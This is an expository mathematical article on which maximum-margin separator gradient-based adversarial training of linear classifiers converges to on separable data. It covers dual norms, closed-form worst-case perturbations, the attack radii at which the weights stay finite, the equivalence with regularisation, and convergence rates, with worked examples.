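# Which max-margin classifier adversarial training of a linear model converges to, and how fast

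## Linear classifiers, margins and gradient descent on separable data

A linear classifier assigns an input to one of two classes by the sign of a weighted sum of its coordinates. The boundary between the classes is a line in the plane and a hyperplane in higher dimensions. If one hyperplane separates the training examples without error, usually infinitely many do, and they differ in how far an adversary must shift an input to change its predicted class. Gradient descent, the standard training method, still converges to one particular separator. Adversarial training shifts each example by the worst perturbation inside a small ball before every update. Does it converge to a different separator, and is that separator more robust?

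Standard training converges extremely slowly to the separator with the largest Euclidean distance to its nearest training example. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves that adversarial training converges to the unit-length weight vector with the largest minimum margin under the worst perturbation, provided the perturbations are small enough to leave the data separable. With Euclidean perturbations, both methods converge to the same separator, and adversarial training can reach it much sooner. With other perturbations, adversarial training generally converges to a separator that withstands them better than the standard one does, and which separator that is depends on the size of the perturbations.

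### Scores and distances

The training set consists of inputs $x_i\in\mathbb{R}^d$ with labels $y_i=\pm1$, for $i=1,\dots,n$. A weight vector $w$ predicts the label of $x$ as the sign of $w\cdot x$, so the decision boundary, where $w\cdot x=0$, passes through the origin. Multiplying each input by its label gives the signed example $z_i=y_ix_i$, and $w$ classifies example $i$ correctly exactly when the score $z_i\cdot w$ is positive. The data are linearly separable if some $w$ makes all $n$ scores positive.

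Forcing the boundary through the origin is a mild restriction, because appending a constant coordinate 1 to every input restores the usual intercept $b$. The resulting maximum-margin classifier generally differs from the textbook support vector machine (the classical maximum-margin classifier), however. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) points out that the relevant squared length becomes $\|w\|^2+b^2$, whereas the textbook version leaves $b$ out of the penalty.

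How far an input sits from the boundary depends on how one measures a perturbation $\delta$. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes to the coordinates, the $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate. All three belong to the family $\|\delta\|_q=(\sum_j|\delta_j|^q)^{1/q}$, with $\ell_\infty$ as the limiting case. Each has a dual norm, which measures the most that a perturbation of size one can add to a score:

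$$\|w\|_p=\max_{\|\delta\|_q\le1}\delta\cdot w,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual, and $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ are dual to each other.

The distance formula follows in two steps. Take an input $x$ with $w\cdot x=s>0$. To reach the boundary a perturbation must satisfy $\delta\cdot w=-s$, and by the definition of the dual norm $|\delta\cdot w|\le\|\delta\|_q\|w\|_p$, so every such perturbation has size at least $s/\|w\|_p$. Now let $v$ be a perturbation of size one that attains the maximum above, so that $v\cdot w=\|w\|_p$. The shift $-(s/\|w\|_p)\,v$ lands exactly on the boundary and has exactly the minimal size. Hence

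$$\text{the } \ell_q \text{ distance from } x \text{ to the boundary}=\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|_p}.$$

For a classifier that gets every example right, the smallest of these distances is its $\ell_q$ margin, $\min_i z_i\cdot w/\|w\|_p$. Rescaling $w$ leaves it unchanged. The best attainable value is

$$\gamma_q=\max_{w\ne0}\ \min_i\frac{z_i\cdot w}{\|w\|_p},$$

and $u_q$ denotes a direction that attains it. On separable data $\gamma_q$ is positive. The direction $u_2$ is unique, but ties can occur for $q=1$ and $q=\infty$.

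The most robust separator depends on the norm used to measure shifts, even for a single signed example, $z=(2,1)$. The $\ell_2$ margin is largest for $w$ along $(2,1)$, with $\gamma_2=\sqrt5$. The $\ell_\infty$ margin is largest for $w=(1,0)$, with $\gamma_\infty=2$, whereas the direction $(2,1)$ withstands an $\ell_\infty$ shift of only $5/3$. The $\ell_1$ margin is largest for $w$ along $(1,1)$, with $\gamma_1=3$.

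### Why the weights never stop growing

Training minimises an average loss over the scores,

$$L(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(z_i\cdot w),$$

by repeated steps $w(t+1)=w(t)-\eta\nabla L(w(t))$ with a fixed step size $\eta$. The usual choices are the exponential loss $\ell(u)=e^{-u}$ and the logistic loss $\ell(u)=\log(1+e^{-u})$. (The robust loss of adversarial training has the same form, with each example's worst perturbation in place of the example.)

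On separable data neither loss has a finite minimiser. Let $v$ be any separating vector. Moving along $v$ raises every score, and both losses fall strictly as a score rises, so $v\cdot\nabla L(w)<0$ and the gradient is nonzero at every $w$. Gradient descent with a small enough step still drives the gradient towards zero, which can happen only if all the scores go to infinity. The loss therefore tends to 0 and the length of $w$ tends to infinity. But $w$ and $10w$ classify every input identically, so we ask whether the direction $w/\|w\|_2$ converges, and to what limit. Researchers call any tendency of the method to favour one separator over the others its implicit bias, because the loss has no explicit term for the margin.

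The answer depends on how the loss decays for large scores, which is called its tail. Soudry and colleagues require an exponential tail. This means that, up to rescaling, $-\ell'(u)$ must lie between $(1-e^{-\mu_-u})e^{-u}$ and $(1+e^{-\mu_+u})e^{-u}$ for large $u$, where $\mu_-$ and $\mu_+$ are positive constants. The exponential and logistic losses both satisfy this condition.

### Where standard training goes, and how slowly

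For such losses, any starting point and any sufficiently small fixed step size, Soudry and colleagues proved that

$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t),\qquad \hat w=\arg\min_w\|w\|_2^2\ \text{ subject to } z_i\cdot w\ge1 \text{ for all } i.$$

The vector $\hat w$ is $u_2$ rescaled so that its smallest score equals 1. Its length is $1/\gamma_2$, and no shorter separator has a smallest score of 1. For almost every dataset, the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded while the $\log t$ term grows, so the direction converges to $u_2$.

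With the exponential loss, example $i$ enters the gradient with weight $e^{-z_i\cdot w}$, which behaves like $t^{-z_i\cdot\hat w}$ along the path above. The examples closest to the boundary, the support vectors, have $z_i\cdot\hat w=1$ and weight of order $1/t$. An example twice as far away has weight of order $1/t^2$, so after a million steps its weight is about a millionth of a support vector's. Late updates are therefore almost entirely combinations of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. This gives $\hat w=\sum_i\alpha_iz_i$, with $\alpha_i\ge0$ and $\alpha_i=0$ for every example that is not a support vector. Such a vector satisfies the optimality conditions of the minimisation problem above, so it is the solution.

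The other mechanism is the slow growth of the norm. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, gives a short proof for the exponential loss in continuous time, with inputs of length at most 1. Projecting the gradient onto $u_2$ shows that $\|\nabla L\|_2\ge\gamma_2L$. Since $L$ falls at the rate $\|\nabla L\|_2^2$, the quantity $1/L$ grows at a rate of at least $\gamma_2^2$, which gives

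$$L(w(t))\le\frac{1}{1/L(w(0))+\gamma_2^2t}.$$

The loss $L$ thus falls like $1/t$. The size of the gradient is at most $L$, so the weights move in steps of order at most $1/t$, which add up to a length $\|w\|_2$ of order at most $\log t$. No score can exceed $\|w\|_2$, so a loss of order $1/t$ also requires a length of at least about $\log t$.

Let $\rho_\perp(t)$ be the part of the remainder perpendicular to $u_2$. To leading order, the directional error, the $\ell_2$ distance between $w(t)/\|w(t)\|_2$ and $u_2$, is $\|\rho_\perp(t)\|_2/\|w(t)\|_2$, or $\gamma_2\|\rho_\perp(t)\|_2/\log t$. If $\rho_\perp(t)$ is fixed, the error shrinks only because $\|w(t)\|_2$ grows.

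Soudry and colleagues show that this cannot be improved in general with an example of one point, $z=(1,0)$, trained in continuous time. The second weight never changes, because the data give it no gradient, while the first equals $\log(t+e^{w_1(0)})$. Started from $w=(0,1)$, the directional error is about $1/\log t$:

| Training time $t$ (steps × step size) | Loss | Directional error |
|---|---|---|
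| $10^3$ | $10^{-3}$ | 0.14 |
| $10^6$ | $10^{-6}$ | 0.072 |
| $10^{12}$ | $10^{-12}$ | 0.036 |

Halving the error means squaring the number of steps, since $\log t^2=2\log t$. An error of 0.01 would take $t=e^{100}$, or roughly $10^{43}$.

One might blame the awkward start, but the slowness survives without it. Take the signed examples $(1,2)$ and $(1,-1)$, for which $u_2=(1,0)$. From any start, the second weight settles at $(\log2)/3\approx0.23$, the value at which the sideways pulls of the two examples cancel, and the directional error is again a constant over $\log t$. Here the margin gap, the shortfall of the current $\ell_2$ margin from $\gamma_2$, also closes at the rate $1/\log t$, which matches the general upper bound of Soudry and colleagues. (In the one-point example the gap closes faster, like $1/\log^2t$, because tilting $w$ slightly away from a single example barely reduces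 its distance.)

The first version of the theorem excluded degenerate datasets, those where some support vector has $\alpha_i=0$. The journal version covers them too, but with a slightly weaker rate of $\log\log t/\log t$ for the directional error. The exclusion hardly matters in practice, because random data from a continuous distribution are degenerate with probability zero.

Bao's own contribution concerns the early phase. In his simulations the direction swings most of the way towards $u_2$ while the norm is still growing, and he proves matching upper and lower bounds for this rough alignment. The guarantee stops at a threshold, however. In general it ensures a cosine of about $\gamma_2$ between $w$ and $u_2$, and about $\sqrt{\gamma_2}$ on favourable data. For $\gamma_2=0.1$ even the better figure is 0.32, an angle of some 72 degrees, and the simulated runs do better than that. Below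 the threshold the $1/\log t$ rate stands as it was. (Bao states it as $1/\log^2t$ because he measures one minus the cosine, which is half the square of the directional error.)

Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) found in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the limit stays $u_2$ for a wide family of losses whose tails fall faster than any polynomial, provided the weights and gradients converge in direction. This fails for polynomial tails such as $u^{-k}$, because doubling all the scores leaves the relative weights of the examples unchanged, so distant examples never lose their influence. Within the family they analysed, the exponential tail gives the best rate for a fixed step size. Their bound for the lighter tail $e^{-u^2}$ is only $1/\sqrt{\log t}$. Faster convergence on clean data requires a different step-size rule. For example, Nacson and colleagues use normalised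 steps to reduce the margin gap to order $\log t/\sqrt t$.

Soudry and colleagues offer the slow drift as a reason to keep training after the training error has reached zero. Their experiment gives this modest support, though it trained a convolutional network on the image dataset CIFAR-10, which the theorem doesn't cover. Validation error fell from 11.1% at epoch 200 to 9.1% at epoch 400, when training error was already 0.07%, and then only to 8.9% by epoch 4,000. Meanwhile, validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The linear theory accounts for that rise. As the weight vector grows, the scores of the misclassified examples become more negative, and the loss on them grows like $\log t$ even if the boundary is improving.

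### Steepest descent in other norms

Gradient descent follows the negative gradient because that direction lowers the loss fastest per unit of Euclidean length. Steepest descent generalises this to any norm $\|\cdot\|$ on the weights, with steps proportional to

$$\Delta w=\arg\min_v\ \nabla L(w)\cdot v+\tfrac12\|v\|^2.$$

The $\ell_2$ norm gives gradient descent. The $\ell_1$ norm gives coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest partial derivative. The $\ell_\infty$ norm gives a method that changes every weight by the same amount, each in the direction opposite to the sign of its partial derivative.

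Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that, for the exponential loss and small enough steps, $\min_iz_i\cdot w(t)/\|w(t)\|$ converges from any starting point to the largest value any weight vector attains. Each method therefore maximises the margin for its own norm, and where the maximiser is unique, the direction of the weights converges to it.

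Gunasekar and colleagues name a margin after the norm on the weights, whereas the subscript in $u_q$ and $\gamma_q$ refers to the norm on the inputs, which is the dual. Coordinate descent, which is steepest descent in the $\ell_1$ norm, therefore converges in direction to $u_\infty$. In the example $z=(2,1)$, the gradient always points along $-(2,1)$, so coordinate descent changes only the first weight and tends to the direction $(1,0)$. Gradient descent tends to the direction $(2,1)$, and $\ell_\infty$ steepest descent to $(1,1)$.

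The proof uses the same inequality as the norm-growth argument above, but with the dual norm of the gradient on the left and the matching margin on the right. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) uses a multi-class form of this bound to analyse noisy gradients. According to *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026), work from 2025 established the corresponding result for steepest descent in the spectral norm (the largest singular value of a weight matrix), which includes the optimiser Muon when it orthogonalises its updates exactly.

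All these methods change the geometry of the step while keeping the loss fixed. Adversarial training with gradient descent changes the loss instead and still takes Euclidean steps, so the steepest-descent theorem does not imply that an $\ell_q$ attack leads to $u_q$.

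## The worst-case perturbation and the attack radius that training can withstand

Each iteration of adversarial training has two stages. Given the current weights $w(t)$, it first finds, for every training example, the shift within the ball that raises the loss most,

$$\delta_i(t)\in\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_q\le c}\ \ell\big(y_i(x_i+\delta)\cdot w(t)\big),$$

and then takes one gradient step on the shifted examples,

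$$w(t+1)=w(t)-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla_w\,\ell\big(y_i(x_i+\delta_i(t))\cdot w\big)\Big|_{w=w(t)}.$$

*Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) states that the gradient treats $\delta_i(t)$ as a constant. For a linear classifier, one can solve for the worst perturbation by hand, and the solution shows that the step is exact even though the perturbation depends on the weights.

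### The perturbation in closed form

The exponential and logistic losses both fall as the score rises, so the worst perturbation is simply the one that lowers the score most. Shifting $x_i$ by $\delta$ shifts the signed example $z_i$ by $e=y_i\delta$, which has the same size, and changes the score by $e\cdot w$. Hölder's inequality, $|e\cdot w|\le\|e\|_q\|w\|_p$, caps the damage at $c\|w\|_p$. The attack reaches the cap with $e=-c\,v(w)$, where $v(w)$ is a vector of $\ell_q$ size one with $v(w)\cdot w=\|w\|_p$. For $1<q<\infty$ and $w\ne0$ there is exactly one such vector, with coordinates

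$$v_j(w)=\operatorname{sign}(w_j)\left(\frac{|w_j|}{\|w\|_p}\right)^{p-1}.$$

The three usual attacks look quite different. The last two columns take $w=(3,4)$ and $c=0.1$.

| Attack | $v(w)$ | Score lost | Shift of $z_i$ | Amount lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | $w/\lVert w\rVert_2$ | $c\lVert w\rVert_2$ | $(-0.06,-0.08)$ | 0.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | the sign of every weight | $c\lVert w\rVert_1$ | $(-0.1,-0.1)$ | 0.7 |
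| $\ell_1$ | the sign of the largest weight, 0 elsewhere | $c\lVert w\rVert_\infty$ | $(0,-0.1)$ | 0.4 |

The shift does not depend on $i$. The attack moves the whole cloud of signed examples rigidly, and every score drops by the same amount. (In the original coordinates, inputs of the two classes move in opposite directions.) The robust loss is therefore

$$L_c(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell\big(z_i\cdot w-c\|w\|_p\big).$$

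Neural networks have no such formula, and training has to approximate the inner maximum.

### Why the step is a true gradient step

Danskin's theorem covers functions of the form $\psi(w)=\max_\delta g(w,\delta)$, where $\delta$ ranges over a compact set. If $\delta^*$ is a maximiser at the current $w$, differentiating $g(w,\delta^*)$ with respect to $w$ while holding $\delta^*$ fixed gives a subgradient of $\psi$. For a convex function, a subgradient is the slope of a plane that touches the graph at $w$ and lies nowhere above it. If the maximiser is unique, the subgradient is the ordinary gradient. Intuitively, a small change in $w$ moves the best perturbation, but near a maximum this movement changes the value only to second order. Charles and colleagues use the theorem to conclude that adversarial training is subgradient descent on the robust loss.

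In the linear case one can also check this directly. For any vector $u$,

$$\|u\|_p\ \ge\ v(w)\cdot u\ =\ \|w\|_p+v(w)\cdot(u-w),$$

so $v(w)$ is a subgradient of the $\ell_p$ norm at $w$. Writing $s_i=z_i\cdot w(t)-c\|w(t)\|_p$ for the score after the attack, the chain rule turns a subgradient step on $L_c$ into

$$w(t+1)=w(t)+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n|\ell'(s_i)|\,\big(z_i-c\,v(w(t))\big),$$

which is exactly the step on the frozen adversarial examples. (The corresponding lemma of Charles and colleagues omits the factor $c$ in front of $v$, although their later updates include it.) The function $L_c$ is also convex, because $c\|w\|_p-z_i\cdot w$ is convex in $w$ and the loss is a convex, increasing function of that quantity. So nothing remains of the min-max game. The examples move at every iteration, but gradient descent is minimising one fixed convex function.

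However, for every attack norm, that function has a kink at $w=0$, where no perturbation changes the model's output. Li and colleagues start training there and use the clean examples for the first step. With $\ell_2$ attacks this is the only kink, though the curvature grows like $c/\|w\|_2$ close to it. An $\ell_1$ attack adds kinks wherever two weights tie for the largest absolute value, and an $\ell_\infty$ attack adds them wherever any weight is zero. For $q$ strictly between 2 and $\infty$, the gradient exists everywhere except the origin, but its rate of change can grow without bound as a weight approaches zero.

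The $\ell_\infty$ kinks matter in practice because the best weights often lie on them. For example, if $z=(2,0.1)$ and $c=1$, the second coordinate is smaller than the radius, so the attack can reverse its sign and the best second weight is zero. The update pushes that weight down in proportion to $0.1-1=-0.9$ when it is positive and up in proportion to $0.1+1=1.1$ when it is negative, so the weight keeps crossing zero. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) adopt the convention that the attack doesn't change a coordinate whose weight is exactly zero, which matches PyTorch's automatic differentiation. They prove that, with a single example that has many such small coordinates, the robust loss rises at infinitely many steps for any constant step size.

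### When the weights stay finite

On clean separable data the weights always diverge. Whether they still do so under attack depends on $c$, and the exponential loss gives the cleanest view of why. The factor $e^{c\|w\|_p}$ is common to all the examples, so $L_c(w)=e^{c\|w\|_p}L(w)$, or

$$\log L_c(w)=\log L(w)+c\|w\|_p.$$

Adversarial training thus minimises the logarithm of the clean loss plus a charge of $c$ per unit of $\ell_p$ length. The weights grow for as long as a longer vector lowers $\log L$ by more than the charge. The negative gradient of $\log L$ is

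$$m(w)=\sum_{i=1}^n\pi_i(w)\,z_i,\qquad \pi_i(w)=\frac{e^{-z_i\cdot w}}{\sum_je^{-z_j\cdot w}},$$

a weighted average of the signed examples that favours those with low scores. By Hölder's inequality again, $\log L$ can fall at a rate of at most $\|m(w)\|_q$ per unit of $\ell_p$ length. At $w=0$ the weights $\pi_i$ are equal and this rate is $\|\bar z\|_q$, where $\bar z=\frac1n\sum_iz_i$ is the average signed example.

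The rate never drops below $\gamma_q$. The vector $m(w)$ lies in the convex hull of the signed examples, which is the set of all their weighted averages, and $\gamma_q$ is the $\ell_q$ distance from the origin to that hull:

$$\gamma_q=\min_{\pi_i\ge0,\ \sum_i\pi_i=1}\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n\pi_iz_i\Big\|_q.$$

One direction of this identity holds because, for any $w$ with $\|w\|_p=1$ and any such weights, the smallest score is at most the weighted average score, which is at most $\|\sum_i\pi_iz_i\|_q$. Von Neumann's minimax theorem gives equality. The attack shifts the hull rigidly by up to $c$, so the identity implies that once $c\ge\gamma_q$, some permitted shift places the origin inside the hull or on its edge. No $w$ can then give all the shifted examples positive scores.

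Li and colleagues proved that for $c<\gamma_q$ the robust loss has infimum zero and no minimiser. If $u_q$ is scaled to $\ell_p$ length $r$, every attacked score is at least $r(\gamma_q-c)$, so the loss is at most $e^{-r(\gamma_q-c)}$, which tends to zero as $r$ grows. No finite vector attains zero because the loss is always positive. The weights therefore diverge, as in standard training, and their direction converges to the robust max-margin direction $u_{2,q}(c)$.

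For $c>\gamma_q$ a finite minimiser exists. Every $w$ leaves some example with a score of at most $\gamma_q\|w\|_p$, which gives

$$L_c(w)\ \ge\ \frac1n\,e^{(c-\gamma_q)\|w\|_p}.$$

Long weight vectors are now expensive. Since $L_c(0)=1$, any minimiser $\hat w$ satisfies $\|\hat w\|_p\le\log n/(c-\gamma_q)$.

If the radius grows further, the minimiser eventually collapses to zero. Starting from $w=0$ and moving along a direction $u$, the robust loss changes at the initial rate

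$$|\ell'(0)|\,\big(c\|u\|_p-\bar z\cdot u\big).$$

This is non-negative for every $u$ exactly when $c\ge\|\bar z\|_q$, and because $L_c$ is convex, a point with no descent direction is a global minimiser. Beyond this radius, a classifier that ignores the input minimises the loss.

The proposition of Li and colleagues omits the case $c=\gamma_q$. In this case, every $w$ gives at least one example an attacked score of zero or less, so the loss cannot fall below $1/n$, and usually no vector attains the infimum. A minimiser can exist only if all the examples are equally far from the boundary of $u_q$, and even then it may not. With a single example, a minimiser does exist, and $\gamma_q=\|\bar z\|_q$, so the range between the two thresholds is empty.

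The smallest case that shows all of this has one input dimension and two signed examples, $z=1$ and $z=3$. All the attack norms coincide in one dimension, so $\gamma_q=1$ and $\|\bar z\|_q=2$ for every $q$. Between these two thresholds, where $1<c<2$, setting the derivative of $L_c$ to zero gives $\hat w=\tfrac12\log\frac{3-c}{c-1}$.

| Radius $c$ | Minimiser $\hat w$ | Infimum of the robust loss |
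|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | none | 0 |
| 1 | none | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 1.47 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 1.9 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| 2 or more | 0 | 1 |

At $c=1.9$ the classifier still classifies both examples correctly, but with scores of only 0.1 and 0.3. In higher dimensions a large radius can reduce accuracy as well as confidence. For example, the signed examples $(10,1)$ and $(-1,1)$ are separable, with $\gamma_2=1$ and $\bar z=(4.5,1)$, whose length is about 4.6. For an $\ell_2$ attack with radius just below this length, the minimiser points almost along $\bar z$, which misclassifies the second example.

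The gap between the thresholds also depends on the norm. Li and colleagues ran their linear experiments on four points whose signed versions are $(-0.5,1)$, $(0.5,1)$, $(0.75,1)$ and $(2,1)$. Here $\gamma_q=1$ for $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but $\|\bar z\|_q$ is 1.69, 1.21 and exactly 1, respectively. The two thresholds therefore coincide under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and the weights go to infinity if the radius is just below 1 but to zero if it is just above. The experiments used radii below both thresholds, with $c=0.95$ for $\ell_2$ and $c=0.5$ for $\ell_\infty$.

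### The link with explicit regularisation

Above $\gamma_q$, adversarial training with the exponential loss has the same solution as standard training with an explicit penalty on the size of the weights. At a minimiser of $\log L(w)+c\|w\|_p$, some subgradient $v$ of the norm satisfies $\nabla L(\hat w)/L(\hat w)+c\,v=0$. Multiplying by $L(\hat w)$ gives the optimality condition for

$$\min_w\ L(w)+\lambda\|w\|_p,\qquad \lambda=c\,L(\hat w).$$

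Li and colleagues proved this equivalence, but their formula for $\lambda$ contains an extra factor $e^{c\|\hat w\|_p}$. In the one-dimensional example with $c=1.5$, the correct penalty $\lambda=0.58$ reproduces $\hat w=0.55$. The printed formula gives $\lambda=1.32$, for which the penalised solution is about 0.17.

Their claim that the minimiser is unique holds for $1<q<\infty$ but can fail for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. For example, with the signed examples $(1,1)$ and $(3,3)$ and an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 1.5, any two non-negative weights that sum to about 0.55 minimise the loss.

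The thresholds $\gamma_q$ and $\|\bar z\|_q$ are the same for the logistic loss, because they depend only on the signs of the attacked scores and on the slope of the loss at zero. However, the factor $e^{c\|w\|_p}$ no longer separates out, and the equivalent penalised problem uses a logistic loss with all scores lowered by the constant $c\|\hat w\|_p$.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor connected robustness with regularisation for support vector machines in 2009. Li and colleagues note that the regularised problem in that work always has a finite solution, whereas the robust loss has one only at large radii. An ordinary penalty adds a positive multiple of $\|w\|_p$ to the loss, which grows without limit along every ray and cannot be offset by a non-negative loss. An attack instead multiplies the exponential loss by a factor that grows with $\|w\|_p$, and below $\gamma_q$ the loss shrinks faster than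 this factor grows. The equivalent penalty weight, $\lambda=c\,L(\hat w)$, likewise vanishes as the clean loss does. Adversarial training can therefore be accurately described as regularisation only above the threshold.

Linear regression also has a threshold radius, but its weights stay finite below it. This is because a regression target fixes the value each prediction should take, whereas a classification loss keeps falling as the score for the correct class rises. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) proves that when there are more parameters than data points and the radius is below the threshold, adversarial training selects the minimum-norm weight vector that fits the data exactly. When there are fewer parameters than data points and the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero, adversarial training at a suitable radius can match ridge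 regression or the Lasso (least squares with a squared $\ell_2$ penalty or an $\ell_1$ penalty, respectively).

### Which side of the threshold a dataset is on

Adding training examples can lower the threshold $\gamma_q$ but never raise it, because the hull can grow towards the origin but never shrink away from it. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) distinguishes a robustly separable regime from a non-separable one by the amount of training data. At the same attack radius, the weights may diverge on a small training set but converge to a finite vector on a larger one.

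The robust training loss can establish that $c<\gamma_q$ without computing $\gamma_q$ in advance. Charles and colleagues observe that with the logistic loss and $\ell_2$ attacks, a robust loss of at most $(\log2)/n$ guarantees a margin of at least $c$. The argument works for every attack norm, because at that loss no single example contributes more than $\log2$ to the sum, so no attacked score is negative. If the robust loss falls strictly below $(\log2)/n$, every attacked score is positive and $c<\gamma_q$. The loss therefore never falls below $(\log2)/n$ when $c\ge\gamma_q$.

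## The max-margin classifier that adversarial training selects

When the attack radius $c$ is below the threshold $\gamma_q$, the robust loss tends to zero along every direction $w$ whose $\ell_q$ margin exceeds $c$. There are usually many such directions, so the loss alone doesn't determine which one training converges to. For the signed example $z=(10,1)$ and an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 0.5, the directions $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$ have $\ell_\infty$ margins of 10, 5.5 and 1. The robust loss therefore tends to zero along all three, even though $(0,1)$ ignores the large coordinate. Gradient descent instead converges to the direction $(19,1)$, whose $\ell_\infty$ margin is 9.55.

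Li, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent Based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, the conference version of the 2019 preprint, define this limit, the robust max-margin direction, as

$$u_{2,q}(c)=\arg\max_{\|w\|_2=1}\ \min_i\ \big(z_i\cdot w-c\|w\|_p\big).$$

The maximum, $\gamma_{2,q}(c)$, is the largest minimum score that a unit-length weight vector can have after the attack. The subscript 2 stands for the Euclidean steps of gradient descent, and $q$ for the attack. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* states the same limit for every attack norm, and Feng and Paudice prove it for $\ell_\infty$ attacks with any constant step size.

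### Three descriptions of the same direction

$u_{2,q}(c)$ is the $\ell_2$ max-margin direction for a dataset in which each signed example $z_i$ is replaced by the $\ell_q$ ball of all its permitted perturbations. For a unit-length $w$, the lowest score in that ball is $z_i\cdot w-c\|w\|_p$. If this number is positive, it is also the Euclidean distance from the ball to the decision boundary.

This picture also gives a way to compute the direction. The previous section identified $\gamma_q$ with the $\ell_q$ distance from the origin to the convex hull of the signed examples. Now thicken the hull by an $\ell_q$ ball of radius $c$. By the same minimax argument, $\gamma_{2,q}(c)$ is the Euclidean distance from the origin to the thickened hull, and $u_{2,q}(c)$ points to the nearest point:

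$$\gamma_{2,q}(c)\,u_{2,q}(c)=\text{the shortest vector of the form }\ \sum_i\pi_iz_i+e,\qquad \pi_i\ge0,\ \ \sum_i\pi_i=1,\ \ \|e\|_q\le c.$$

A closed convex set has exactly one point nearest to the origin, so the limit is unique for every attack norm, including $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$, where several directions can tie for $u_q$.

Li and colleagues start from a different description, which they call the robust support vector machine:

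$$\min_w\ \tfrac12\|w\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_i\cdot w\ \ge\ 1+c\|w\|_p\ \text{ for all } i.$$

Without the term $c\|w\|_p$, this is the problem that standard training solves. To see that its solution points along $u_{2,q}(c)$, write $F(w)=\min_iz_i\cdot w-c\|w\|_p$ for the smallest attacked score. Doubling $w$ doubles $F(w)$, so the definition of $\gamma_{2,q}(c)$ implies

$$F(w)\ \le\ \gamma_{2,q}(c)\,\|w\|_2\quad\text{for every } w,$$

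and among nonzero vectors equality holds only along $u_{2,q}(c)$. The constraints require $F(w)\ge1$. Any vector that satisfies them therefore has length at least $1/\gamma_{2,q}(c)$, and only $u_{2,q}(c)/\gamma_{2,q}(c)$ is that short.

Moving the attack term to the other side of the same inequality gives the remaining description:

$$\min_i z_i\cdot w\ \le\ \gamma_{2,q}(c)\,\big(\|w\|_2+\kappa\|w\|_p\big),\qquad \kappa=\frac{c}{\gamma_{2,q}(c)}.$$

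The sum in brackets is itself a norm, a mixture of the norm that governs the steps and the dual of the attack norm. The ratio of the smallest clean score to this mixed norm is at most $\gamma_{2,q}(c)$, again with equality only along $u_{2,q}(c)$. The limit is therefore the max-margin classifier for the mixed norm, or equivalently the direction of the solution to

$$\min_w\ \|w\|_2+\kappa\|w\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_i\cdot w\ge1\ \text{ for all } i.$$

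Li and colleagues call it the maximum mixed-norm margin classifier. They deduce from the optimality conditions that a suitable weight exists, but don't give its value. By the formula for $\kappa$, the weight is zero at radius $c=0$, so only the $\ell_2$ norm remains. As $c$ approaches $\gamma_q$, $\gamma_{2,q}(c)$ falls to zero, so $\kappa$ tends to infinity and the $\ell_p$ norm dominates.

The margin for the mixed norm is also a distance in input space. In this distance, a perturbation has size at most one if it splits into a part of $\ell_2$ length at most 1 and a part of $\ell_q$ size at most $\kappa$. Scaling the set of these perturbations by $\gamma_{2,q}(c)$ gives the sum of a Euclidean ball of radius $\gamma_{2,q}(c)$ and an attack ball of radius $c$. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack in the plane, this sum is a square with straight edges of length $2c$ and rounded corners of radius $\gamma_{2,q}(c)$.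 It is a disc at $c=0$ and becomes a square as $c$ approaches $\gamma_\infty$.

(Two misprints in the conference version can confuse a reader here. The proof that the robust support vector machine agrees with the definition has an $\ell_2$ norm in the constraints where it needs $\ell_p$, and the description of the enlarged dataset has $\ell_p$ balls where it needs $\ell_q$ balls. Neither affects the result.)

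### Testing the dual-norm summary

A common summary of this theory is that adversarial training finds the max-margin classifier in the dual of the attack norm, which is $u_q$. How far off is it? For a unit-length separator $w$, the smallest attacked score factorises as

$$\min_i z_i\cdot w-c\|w\|_p=(\ell_2\text{ margin of }w)\times\Big(1-\frac{c}{\ell_q\text{ margin of }w}\Big).$$

For each separator $w$, this quantity plotted against $c$ is a straight line that starts at the $\ell_2$ margin of $w$ when $c = 0$ and reaches zero when $c$ equals the $\ell_q$ margin of $w$. Training at radius $c$ selects the separator whose line is highest at that $c$. The line for $u_2$ starts highest, and the line for $u_q$ reaches zero at the largest $c$.

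With an $\ell_2$ attack the two margins are equal, so all the lines have slope $-1$ and never cross. The line of $u_2$ is highest at every radius below $\gamma_2$, so $u_{2,2}(c)=u_2$ and $\gamma_{2,2}(c)=\gamma_2-c$. The summary is correct in this case, but standard training has the same limit. This explains why *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* finds that $\ell_2$ adversarial training has no effect on accuracy on clean inputs as long as the data remain robustly separable. The result is for data from two Gaussian clouds, with the number of examples growing in proportion to the dimension. Training against $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ attacks lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

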